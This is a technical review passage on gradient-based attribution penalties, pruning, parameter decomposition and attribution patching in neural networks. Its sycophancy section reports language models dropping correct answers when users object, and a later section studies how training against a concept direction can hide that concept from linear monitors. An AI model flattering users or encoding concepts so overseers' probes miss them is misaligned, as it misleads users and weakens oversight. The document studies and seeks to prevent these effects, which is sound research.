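| Noise | $s(z+\xi v)-s(z)$ | $\xi\,\langle w,v\rangle$ | $\sigma^2\,\langle w,v\rangle^2$ |
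| Shuffle | $s(z+(\tilde a-a)v)-s(z)$ | $(\tilde a-a)\,\langle w,v\rangle$ | $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\langle w,v\rangle^2$ |
| Deletion | $s(z-av)-s(z)$ | $-a\,\langle w,v\rangle$ | $\mathbb{E}(a^2)\,\langle w,v\rangle^2$ |

With a linear readout on fixed activations, all five penalties have the same optimum if the lowest task loss can be reached without using the concept. Each penalty equals $c\,\langle w,v\rangle^2$, where $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the readout's weights, provided the activations vary along $v$. Suppose some readout with $\langle w,v\rangle=0$ reaches $R_{\min}$, the lowest task loss of any linear readout. Its penalty is zero, so its total loss is $R_{\min}$. No readout can have a lower total, and a readout matches it only if its task loss is $R_{\min}$ and its penalty is zero. So for every $\lambda>0$ and every attribution in the table, the best readouts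 are exactly those with task loss $R_{\min}$ and $\langle w,v\rangle=0$.

If no such readout exists, because the concept carries information that nothing else does, then training has to trade accuracy against reliance on the concept. The penalties still give the same result once $\lambda$ is rescaled to give the same $\lambda c$, but the rescaling can be large. If half the pictures have land backgrounds and a coordinate of 3, and the other half have water backgrounds and a coordinate of 5, then $c$ is 17 for gradient times input and deletion, 2 for shuffle and 1 for the gradient.

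For a linear readout with the squared error $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$, we can apply the gradient penalty without putting an attribution in the loss. Adding the noise $\xi v$ to the activations during ordinary training raises the expected loss by $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\langle w,v\rangle^2$, which is the penalty with $\lambda=\sigma^2/2$. Projection instead removes the coordinate $a$ before the readout, so the readout's weight along $v$ receives no gradient and keeps its initial value. The dependence therefore returns if someone later switches the projection off.

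### Waterbirds without counterexamples

To test the penalties, Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training pictures in which bird and background always match. They estimated the background direction from 128 other pictures, which show 64 birds, each on both backgrounds. Half of these pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background, so the method uses counterexamples, but it needs no bird-type labels for them. The test set has 256 new birds, each on both backgrounds, so accuracy on it measures whether changing the background changes the answer.

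The network was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured whether the original background direction still detected the background after training. They report AUROC, the probability that a picture with water scores higher than a picture with land. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Encoder | Layer of the penalty | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC of the original direction |
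|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, no penalty | – | 51.6% | – |
| Frozen, linear readout | Final | Above 95% | As before training |
| Trained | Final | 93–97.7% | Near 1 for gradient and noise, near 0.5 for the most accurate penalties |
| Trained | Block 9 | 85.9–93.8% | 0.98–1.0 |

With a frozen encoder, a three-layer readout reached above 94% accuracy for every penalty, almost as high as the linear readout. The theoretical equivalence therefore held approximately for a mildly curved readout. Projection and two other erasure methods, LEACE and INLP, also reached comparable accuracy with a frozen encoder, but they change the activations, and the original direction could no longer detect the background.

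At block 9, shuffle did best and gradient times input did worst. The readout from block 9 includes the remaining transformer blocks, so it is far from linear. A small derivative at one activation is therefore a less reliable guide to what happens when the background changes completely. Shuffle tests a larger, realistic change by giving each picture another picture's coordinate. This may explain its lead, although the results average only three runs.

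These accuracies are far above the 56.1% that Rao and colleagues reached with bounding boxes, although the two studies used different networks and annotations. Near-perfect confounding is not an obstacle in itself if the network already represents bird and background separately.

### Detecting a concept and penalising it

A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one to penalise. Suppose one activation coordinate is the background plus the brightness of the photograph, $z_1=c+n$, and another is the brightness alone, $z_2=n$, where $c$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. Changing the background changes only $z_1$, so the difference of means points along $(1,0)$. The best detector points along $(1,-1)$, since $z_1-z_2$ cancels the brightness and equals $c$ exactly.

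A penalty on the gradient along $(1,-1)$ pushes the readout to weight both coordinates equally. It therefore penalizes the readout $z_2$, which ignores the background, but not $z_1+z_2$, which depends fully on it. In general, the best linear detector points along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $v$ is the direction in which the concept moves them. The two directions match only when $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, for example when the activations vary equally in all directions.

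The choice of direction to penalise made a large difference on Waterbirds. In a separate comparison using a frozen encoder, gradient times input and the same penalty strength for both directions, penalising the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalising the direction of a logistic-regression detector gave about 80%. The direction of the best least-squares detector did even worse, at 61% for a linear readout and 63% for a nonlinear one. Fel and colleagues also tried a range of directions between the detector and the main axis of variation in the activations. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved from the detector towards the difference of means, then levelled off, and fell once the direction began to follow variation unrelated to the background.

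Dreyer and colleagues had earlier measured the problem directly by inserting a shortcut into images, recording how the activations moved, and comparing this movement with several estimates of the concept direction. The average movement had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with an estimate based on covariance, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference of means. The similarity was below 0.6 for estimates from support-vector machines and other classifiers. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) attribute the lower similarity to distractors, which are signals that a classifier uses to separate the two groups better even though they are unrelated to the concept. Brightness is the distractor in the example above.

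### Re-encoding under a fixed direction

When the encoder is trainable, a penalty on a fixed direction stops working after a while. In the Waterbirds experiments, worst-group accuracy rose at first, but the difference of means between land and water pictures moved away from the penalised direction. The readout had become insensitive to the old direction, and the encoder was learning to encode the background along a new one.

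Fel and colleagues explain this with a small linear model. An encoder $W$ turns the inputs $x$ into activations, a projection $P$ removes the concept's old direction, and a head $u$ gives the output $\hat y=u^\top PWx$. The projection represents the limit of a very strong penalty. Let $x_\bullet$ be the unwanted input, $W_\bullet$ the column of $W$ that encodes it, and $e$ the prediction error. Gradient descent then changes the encoding at the rate

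$$\dot W_\bullet=-(Pu)\,\mathbb{E}(e\,x_\bullet).$$

Neither factor on the right depends on $W_\bullet$. So even if the projection removes the concept perfectly, training immediately begins to rebuild it, as long as the error correlates with the concept. The new encoding grows along $Pu$, the direction the head already uses for the wanted features.

For example, suppose an encoder stores the bird's body in its first coordinate and the water in its second, and the head adds the two. The target is also their sum, and body and water vary independently with variance 1. Removing the second coordinate leaves an error equal to minus the water, so $\mathbb{E}(e\,x_\bullet)=-1$, while $Pu=(1,0)$. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds a tenth of the water to the first coordinate, and the output regains a tenth of its dependence on the water.

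The remedy is to re-estimate $v$ during training from the same paired pictures. In their main experiments, the researchers did this every 100 steps. They also varied the interval for gradient times input at the final layer, with ten runs per interval. With an interval of 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With an interval of 5,000 steps, the attribution increased again between updates and accuracy took longer to improve. A suitable interval depends on the learning rate and on how much using the concept would lower the task loss, so it has to be chosen for each training run.

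The pressure to rebuild reliance on the concept is weaker when other features can replace it. In a simplified version of the linear model, recovery has two phases. First, the wanted features take over part of the concept's role while reliance on the concept partly recovers. Then the rest of that reliance returns much more slowly. When the correlation between the concept and its replacement features is 0.95, stopping between the phases leaves 53% of the original reliance but only about 2% of the loss that the projection caused. When the correlation is zero, recovery has no separate phases, and stopping early has no benefit. Training to convergence restores the original reliance whenever the correlation is below 1.

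### Ignoring the concept or erasing it

The equivalence proof assumes that the constants $c$ are fixed. For the gradient and noise penalties, they stay fixed even when the encoder is trainable. For gradient times input and deletion, $c$ is $\mathbb{E}(a^2)$, and for shuffle it is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$, so training can lower these three penalties by changing the activations. If every picture has the same coordinate along $v$, the shuffle penalty is zero for any readout. If that coordinate is zero, the gradient-times-input and deletion penalties are zero too.

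Fel and colleagues tracked the average final-layer activation for each of the four combinations of bird and background. Under the gradient penalty, all four averages moved but remained separate. Under gradient times input with a regularly updated direction, the land and water averages merged for each kind of bird. A newly trained nonlinear detector also failed to detect the background, which suggests that information about the background had largely disappeared from the layer instead of moving to another direction.

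In another experiment, they multiplied the gradient flowing through the factor $a$ by a number from 0 (a stop-gradient) to 1 (the usual penalty). For small multipliers, the original direction detected the background as well as it did without a penalty. Above a critical multiplier, it abruptly failed, and this critical multiplier was lower for stronger penalties.

For a bird classifier, erasing the background is harmless and may even be safer, since later layers can't use information that has been removed. Erasing a concept is worse when the network needs it for another purpose or when someone wants to monitor it. For example, a model that screens job applications might need to represent gender to check the grammar of a reference letter, without using it in the score.

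### Chest X-rays and conditional rules

For the medical test, Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead. In the training set of 1,152 X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Each classifier was a linear readout on a frozen medical image encoder. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without a penalty and 56.0% for the same readout trained on balanced data. Penalising a drain direction estimated from 600 annotated X-rays closed most of this gap.

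They then tried to find the shortcut without naming it. A sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, supplied 120 features that separated the two diagnoses. A language model scored how spurious each feature seemed, based on the five X-rays where the feature was strongest. One version of the prompt mentioned drains, and another described spurious cues only in general terms. The researchers used the highest-scoring features to label X-rays as showing a shortcut or not, and estimated up to eight directions from these labels. The results with several of the attributions, including the gradient and gradient times input, matched or exceeded those of balanced training.

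Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains differ in position and angle, or because the features also covered electrodes, text and image borders. But the test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points, and a small lead over balanced training could be chance. The procedure also depended partly on drain annotations, because the researchers used the language model's features to label the same 600 X-rays, which they had selected to contain equal numbers with and without drains. Even the balanced classifier was wrong on 44% of its worst group, so the penalty repaired a shortcut in a classifier that was already weak.

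A penalty can also depend on whether a sparse autoencoder feature is active. Fel and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 1 if a chosen feature was active and by 0 otherwise, to train rules such as "rely on the tee when one is visible, otherwise on the golf ball". They tested this rule by masking parts of the pictures. When a tee was visible, hiding it lowered the "golf ball" logit by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by 7%. For a readout trained to rely on the ball, hiding the ball lowered the logit by about 50% and hiding the tee had no effect. Both readouts used a frozen encoder and covered a single class.

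### Sycophancy in language models

A sycophantic language model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Fel and colleagues measured this by asking multiple-choice questions, telling the model that its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed the answer. They built on Blank and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3, an openly published language model, became much more sycophantic during preference training. This stage raises the probability of the chosen reply in each pair relative to the rejected one.

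A language model classified fewer than 1% of the replies in the training data as sycophantic, so there was little to remove. More of these were rejected replies than chosen ones. A larger model had written most of the chosen replies and a much smaller one the rejected replies. The larger model is over ten times as sycophantic, so training on the contrast between the two models' replies probably transmits a tendency that no individual reply shows. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most strongly activated a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly.

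The penalty used the preference margin as the readout. The concept direction was the difference between the model's average activations when it gives in and when it holds to its answer. Before using such a direction, the researchers checked that it affected behaviour. Adding it to the activations or subtracting it moved the share of changed answers between 90% and 0%, while a random direction lowered the share only to 43%.

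Gradient times input gave the best result. The penalised 7-billion-parameter model was about as sycophantic as before preference training and kept nearly all the gains on six benchmarks. Filtering the data, changing the rewards and adding instructions to the training prompts did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and useful learning. Gradient times input also worked for models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, at penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is least certain for the largest model, because preference training had raised its sycophancy less.

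Noise and shuffle failed in this setting, although both had worked on Waterbirds. The equivalence proof doesn't apply here, since the readout contains half of a transformer and the encoder is trainable. Fel and colleagues suspect that gradient times input succeeds because it changes the direction of the weight updates strongly enough, but they don't test this separately.

Most of the change occurred below the penalised layer, although the penalty's name suggests that the layers above it learn to ignore the concept. The researchers copied blocks from the penalised model into one that had gone through ordinary preference training. Copying the five blocks that ended at the penalised layer, layer 17 of 32, produced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, while copying single blocks from above it produced none. The penalty therefore seems to have mainly changed what reaches the readout.

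In one run that they examined closely, the researchers updated the direction every ten steps. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly trained linear detector still perfectly separated sycophantic replies from the others. This is weaker evidence for monitoring than it appears, because the test was easy. The test replies came from five templates for giving in, such as an apology for the mistake, and five for standing firm, and the detector used the activations on those same words. Almost any language model would represent an apology differently from a refusal to back down. A harder test would be to predict, before the reply begins, whether the model will give in.

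The measure of sycophancy also counts every changed answer. A model that ignored justified corrections would get a low score too, so the results don't show whether the penalised models still accept a correction when the user is right.

### Does updating the direction hide the concept?

Several researchers had objected to this kind of training before the November paper appeared. A LessWrong post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, discussed earlier plans by Goodfire, the company where Fel and colleagues work. It repeated the common warning that optimising against an interpretability method eventually makes the method unreliable, but left open whether Goodfire's approach avoids this. Nanda (2026) was more favourable in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, arguing that if the model has another good way to do the task, a penalty only has to be harder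 to get around than that alternative is to learn. Waterbirds is such a case, since the bird predicts the label as well as the background does. In the linear model above, by contrast, the unwanted input carries information that nothing else supplies, and training restores it.

Nanda was more worried about methods that regularly retrain their detector, for example every 100 steps, because they could produce models whose representations are hard to read. Re-estimating the concept direction is one such method. Fel and colleagues studied this risk in a small residual network by re-estimating the direction and projecting it out at different intervals. With intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt the concept in a form that a linear detector could read. With intervals of ten steps or fewer, a linear detector found almost nothing, yet the network's accuracy was 0.80, when the best possible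 was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it. A nonlinear detector recovered the concept almost perfectly.

The network had stored the concept as a product with another feature. Suppose $x_\bullet$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and another feature $f$ is equally often $+1$ and $-1$. The product $x_\bullet f$ then averages zero for both backgrounds, so no linear detector can use it alone, but multiplying it by $f$ recovers $x_\bullet$. Later layers can recover the concept in a similar way. When the researchers applied LEACE at block 9 of DINOv2, a new linear detector scored 0.59 there and a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear detectors worked again.

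These failures came from projection and LEACE, which remove the concept's linear trace completely, and the small network was trained only once. The attribution penalties at block 9 left the background easy to detect with the original direction, even though the researchers updated the penalised direction every 100 steps. So the evidence supports Nanda's concern for erasure methods but not yet for attribution penalties, at least in runs of this length. Fel and colleagues consider it an open question whether their favourable results would hold for the largest models and longer training. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

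## Gradient attributions for choosing which parts of a network to keep

All the penalties so far include the attribution as a term in the loss. Attributions can also guide training by determining which parts of a network to keep. Researchers score the parts, keep those with the highest scores, and compute the loss from what remains. This doesn't require double backpropagation, because the scores are only used to rank the parts. But it also means that minimizing the loss can't directly correct a wrong score.

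### Pruning

Using gradients to select parts of a network is older than most uses of gradients as explanations. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) proposed training a network to a set level of performance, measuring the relevance of each unit, removing the least relevant units, and repeating. They hoped the smaller network would generalise better and that people could describe it with a few rules.

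Reed and Marks (1999) explain the measure in *Neural Smithing*. A unit's relevance is the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid a separate test for every unit, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's output $o_j$ by a gate $\alpha_j$, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it has no influence. The derivative with respect to the gate then gives a first-order estimate of the relevance:

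$$E(\alpha_j=0)-E(\alpha_j=1)\;\approx\;-\frac{\partial E}{\partial\alpha_j}\bigg|_{\alpha_j=1}=-\,o_j\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial o_j}.$$

The last step applies the chain rule and gives gradient times input with a minus sign, where the unit's output is the feature and the error is the quantity to explain. Mozer and Smolensky used a linear error here because the derivative of a squared error would shrink as the network fitted its data, as it does in penalties on the loss gradient.

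Molchanov and colleagues applied the same estimate to image networks. They removed whole feature maps, the grids of activations that single filters produce. VGG-16 has 4,224 of them, which makes $2^{4224}$ possible selections, so they removed one map at a time and fine-tuned the network between removals. For a map with activations $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and a loss $C$, the score on one example is

$$\Theta=\Bigl|\frac1M\sum_{m}\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_m}\,z_m\Bigr| .$$

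The method averages this score over examples and rescales the scores within each layer, because raw scores vary in size with depth. It also subtracts a small amount from the scores of maps that take a lot of computation, so that it removes them sooner.

An earlier pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, dropped the first-order term, whose signed average is near zero after training, and used second derivatives. But if the term is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. Molchanov and colleagues' score therefore ranks maps by how sensitive the loss is to them in individual cases. Computing the second derivatives took 30 times as long in their implementation, although they say a better one might need only 50% more time.

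*Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that these scores matched the measured effects of removing each map more closely than rival criteria did. In a network that recognises hand gestures, pruning cut the computation for one prediction from over 37 billion operations to 3 billion, and accuracy fell by 2.6%. The survey adds that, as researchers acknowledged in 2019, the method assumes all layers are equally important, an assumption that fails in networks with skip connections, such as ResNets.

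Removing one map at a time gives some protection against bad scores. Suppose two maps each contribute 0.8 to an output that levels off at 1. Both have a gradient of zero, so a method that removed every low-scoring map at once would delete both and lose the whole output. Removing only one leaves the output at 0.8, below saturation, so the other map's score rises from 0 to 0.8. A poor choice also shows up as lower accuracy, which fine-tuning can partly restore.

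### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) gave the score more influence in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted to take a trained network apart into its mechanisms, the separate pieces of computation that it uses on different inputs. One mechanism, such as the knowledge that the sky is blue, may be spread over many neurons and several layers. They therefore write the network's complete list of weights $\theta^*$ as a sum of components,

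$$\theta^*=\sum_{c}P_c ,$$

where each $P_c$ is a list as long as $\theta^*$. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components and leaves the original network unchanged. A training step runs as follows.

1. Run the original network on an input $x$ and backpropagate from each of its $d$ outputs to the weights.
2. Give every component an attribution:
$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Bigl(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Bigr)^{2}} .$$
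3. Keep the components with the highest attributions and add them up to form a reduced set of weights.
4. Run the network again with the reduced weights.
5. Update the components to lower three losses.

The inner sum in the attribution is gradient times input with weights in place of inputs. It estimates how much output $o$ would fall if we subtracted the component from the weights. The faithfulness loss makes the components add up to the original weights, and the minimality loss makes the reduced network reproduce the original output. The simplicity loss favours components with low-rank matrices, which use few independent directions.

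A linear bird classifier with the score $b+2w$ shows how the losses act on the selection. For a bird on land ($b=1$, $w=0$), the gradient with respect to the two weights is $(1,0)$. If the components are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, their attributions are 1 and 0, and keeping only the first gives the correct score of 1. If training instead starts with two identical components, $(0.5,1)$ and $(0.5,1)$, each has an attribution of 0.5, and keeping either one gives a score of 0.5. The minimality loss then raises the body weight in the component that was kept, and the faithfulness loss lowers it in the other.

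Matching the output isn't enough to identify mechanisms. The components could be unrelated expert networks, plus one more component for whatever is left over. They would have the right sum, and a single expert would suffice on each input, but they would reveal nothing about the original network. Braun and colleagues therefore want to be able to remove any combination of unneeded components, wholly or in part, without changing the output. Testing every combination is impossible, so they use the attribution as a proxy.

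They also tried penalising the attributions, much like the penalties in earlier sections, instead of selecting the top few. This worked less well in early trials, for reasons they do not know, and they did not explore it thoroughly.

### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose parts they thought they knew. One network compresses features into fewer dimensions than there are features, then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column of weights, so the correct components are the columns. APD found their directions almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for forty features in ten. But the components were only 0.89 and 0.94 times the correct length.

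Another network computes 100 functions, one for each input, with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function. When the researchers removed half of the components at random but kept those for the active inputs, the output barely changed. Removing those raised the error sharply. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

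These results took extensive tuning, and the hardest setting to choose was the number of components to keep. In the 100-function task, one input is active on average, but the number varies, so the researchers kept an average of 1.28 components per example to avoid having too few. APD then used the extra components to spread some functions over several components. With an average of exactly 1, more components implemented two functions. In a realistic network, nobody would know the right average in advance. On a hand-coded network, minor changes to the settings caused large differences in the results, and the researchers describe the result they show as cherry-picked.

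Braun and colleagues suspected that the first-order score was one cause of this fragility. They noted that such scores become unreliable where part of a network is saturated, for example in an attention layer that puts nearly all its weight on one token, and suggested replacing them with integrated gradients or learned masks. The method also needed a lot of memory, because every component was as large as the whole network.

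### Learning what can be removed

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the attribution with a learned mask in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). They split each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one, which read a single direction in the incoming activations and write a single direction to the output. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the subcomponent that has to stay on the current input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

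$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At $g=1$ the subcomponent stays whole, while at $g=0$ any part of it may disappear. The loss compares the output of this randomly damaged network with the original output. By itself, the comparison would push every $g$ to 1, so the researchers add a penalty on $g$. Since $r$ does not depend on $g$, the mask is a smooth function of $g$, and ordinary backpropagation can train the predictor.

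SPD and gradient attribution give different results for the function $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$. If one subcomponent supplies all of $x$, its gradient attribution is zero, and APD would rank it last. In SPD, setting $g=0$ allows masks below ½, which lower the output, and the average squared error is 1/6. The error falls to zero only when $g$ reaches ½. This value is correct because the network can lose up to half of this subcomponent without changing its output.

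Bushnaq and colleagues explain that if the attributions in APD are wrong, the wrong components run, and training makes those components compute the function. A systematic error in the scores therefore becomes part of the decomposition, even if the output ends up matching. In SPD, by contrast, setting an importance too low raises the loss whenever a random ablation exposes the error. This direct test requires a trained predictor and additional runs of the ablated network, one for the whole network and one for each weight matrix. SPD still uses memory more efficiently than APD overall, because its subcomponents are much smaller.

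SPD recovered the columns of the first toy network more accurately:

| Network | Cosine similarity, APD | Cosine similarity, SPD | Relative length, APD | Relative length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

SPD also succeeded where APD had failed. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix, which changes nothing, into the middle of the smaller network, SPD found the five columns plus two subcomponents for the new matrix. It also decomposed a three-layer version of the function network, although these results depended on the random seed.

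SPD also overturned one of APD's findings. APD had divided the output weights of the 100-function network into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which makes them one large component. The researchers had been unsure which result to expect, and they now consider APD's wrong. They blame the number of components kept, not the gradient scores.

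The comparison between the methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of gradient attributions. SPD also dropped the fixed number of components and the simplicity loss, which had probably shortened the components, and it lets every subcomponent learn from every example. Bushnaq and colleagues list all these changes as likely reasons for the improvement.

### From toy networks to a language model

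In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 of these remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token.

At this scale, random ablation missed serious failures. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents affect an output, half adding 1 and half subtracting 1, so that together they cancel. Independent random masks typically leave a total of about 3 in either direction, but keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones would change the output by 50. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also uses gradient ascent to find the most damaging masks and trains against them.

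An unlimited search would be too strict, because it could add up tiny amounts of noise from parts the model hardly uses. The researchers want to catch masks that do damage across many texts. In training, they carry the masks over between batches and adjust them in three steps per batch. In evaluation, all the texts in a batch share the same masks.

The table gives the loss on new text for several versions of the model. The last column shows how much of the original training run it took to reach the same loss.

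| Version | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random ablation of unneeded subcomponents | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The selected subcomponents thus reproduce a much less trained model, even though the losses look similar. Under adversarial masks, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents still matter a great deal, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

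The researchers also show how misleading a small selection of subcomponents can be. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the fewest subcomponents that preserve this prediction, using three different tests.

| Test used in the selection | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| Run the selection by itself | 6 | Below 0.0005 |
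| Random masks on the rest | 14 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks on the rest | 150 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents raise the probability to 0.895 when run by themselves, but they do not suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely. The prediction collapses when an adversary switches some of those parts back on, so the high probability does not show that the six subcomponents are all that matters. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the published work that uses masks to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

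The better test takes a lot of computation. The predictor of causal importance is now an eight-layer transformer, and its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps decompose. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps.

VPD still uses gradient times input after training, to trace how one subcomponent influences another. The researchers multiply the derivative of the target with respect to the source by the source's activation and causal importance. They block gradients through all other subcomponents to isolate the direct influence. They warn that saturated attention can make these attributions too small. Such an error would put a misleading arrow in a diagram of the model but leave the subcomponents unchanged.

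## First-order estimates against measured interventions in language models

We can check a gradient-based score in a language model by changing one component's activation, rerunning the layers after it, and comparing the actual change in the output with the gradient's estimate. Both are for the same intervention, so the difference between them is the error of the first-order approximation.

This kind of measurement, called activation patching, uses two prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the example "City: Barcelona, Country:", which a model should complete with "Spain", and the same prompt with Beijing. They run the model on the Barcelona prompt but replace the activation of one neuron or attention head with its value from the Beijing prompt. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each compute their own attention weights.) If the log-probability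 of "Spain" falls a lot, the answer depends on what that component computes about the city.

Each measurement takes a forward pass. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, so measuring all of them would take 2.7 billion passes. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. If $M$ is the output, $a$ the component's activation on the first prompt and $a'$ its activation on the second, the measured effect $\Delta$ and its estimate $\hat\Delta$ are

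$$\Delta=M(a')-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot(a'-a).$$

Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient times input with the second prompt's activation as the baseline.

### Early comparisons

The first comparisons gave mixed results. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimated the effects of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2=0.27$) and were about twice as large on average. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activations of the worst outliers from one prompt's value to the other's, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change.

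Yet the estimates were good at finding circuits, the small parts of a network that perform a particular task. Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges and compared them with circuits that earlier researchers had found for three tasks. On average, this recovered the circuits better than ACDC, a much slower search that measures effects by activation patching, although ACDC did better on one task. Finding a circuit only requires separating large effects from small ones. In one task, the model has to complete "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". Only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. A training penalty is more demanding because it uses each score's size and derivative as well as its rank.

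The estimate fails completely for some metrics, such as the KL divergence between the patched and original predictions. This divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so its gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues note that every component would therefore get a score of zero.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters for important components that attribution patching misses. Many of these were queries and keys. An attention head gives each token a query and a key, multiplies one token's query by the other tokens' keys to get attention scores, and turns the scores into weights with softmax.

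Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 6 and 0. The first token's weight is $e^6/(e^6+1)=0.9975$. If the first token contributes 1 to the output and the second contributes 0, the output equals this weight. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is

$$0.9975\times(1-0.9975)\approx 0.0025 .$$

If the other prompt's key lowers the score from 6 to 0, the weight falls to 0.5 and the output falls by 0.498. Attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.015, which is 34 times too small, because it multiplies the tiny initial slope by 6. When the score rises from 0 to 6 instead, the initial slope is 0.25 and the predicted rise in output is 1.5, which is three times too large.

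The improved method, AtP\*, computes the softmax exactly and approximates only what comes after it. It computes the attention weights that the replaced query or key would produce, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the example this gives −0.498, the correct answer. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, and it greatly reduced the number of important components that the estimate missed.

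### Cancelling effects

A component can also affect the output along several paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the approximation overestimates the second path's effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1.

To find such components, AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. In one of the neurons that the correction recovered, the direct effect was 12 times the total effect. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

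Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter and then measure the components with the highest scores. This exposes overestimates, but a component whose effect is badly underestimated may never be measured. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect they missed.

### When components stand in for each other

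Recomputing the softmax doesn't help when two tokens carry the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the derivative of the output $z$ with respect to an attention score $a_j$ as

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. In their example, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and contribute values of 1, 1 and 0. For the first token, the sum is $0.5\times(1-1)+0\times(1-0)=0$, although neither of the first two weights is saturated.

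The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a single change. If we remove the first score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token and the output stays at 1. Activation patching would also find an effect of zero. The output falls only if we remove both scores. This is the same interaction as in the saturated network where either of two features is enough, and the Shapley value would again credit both scores.

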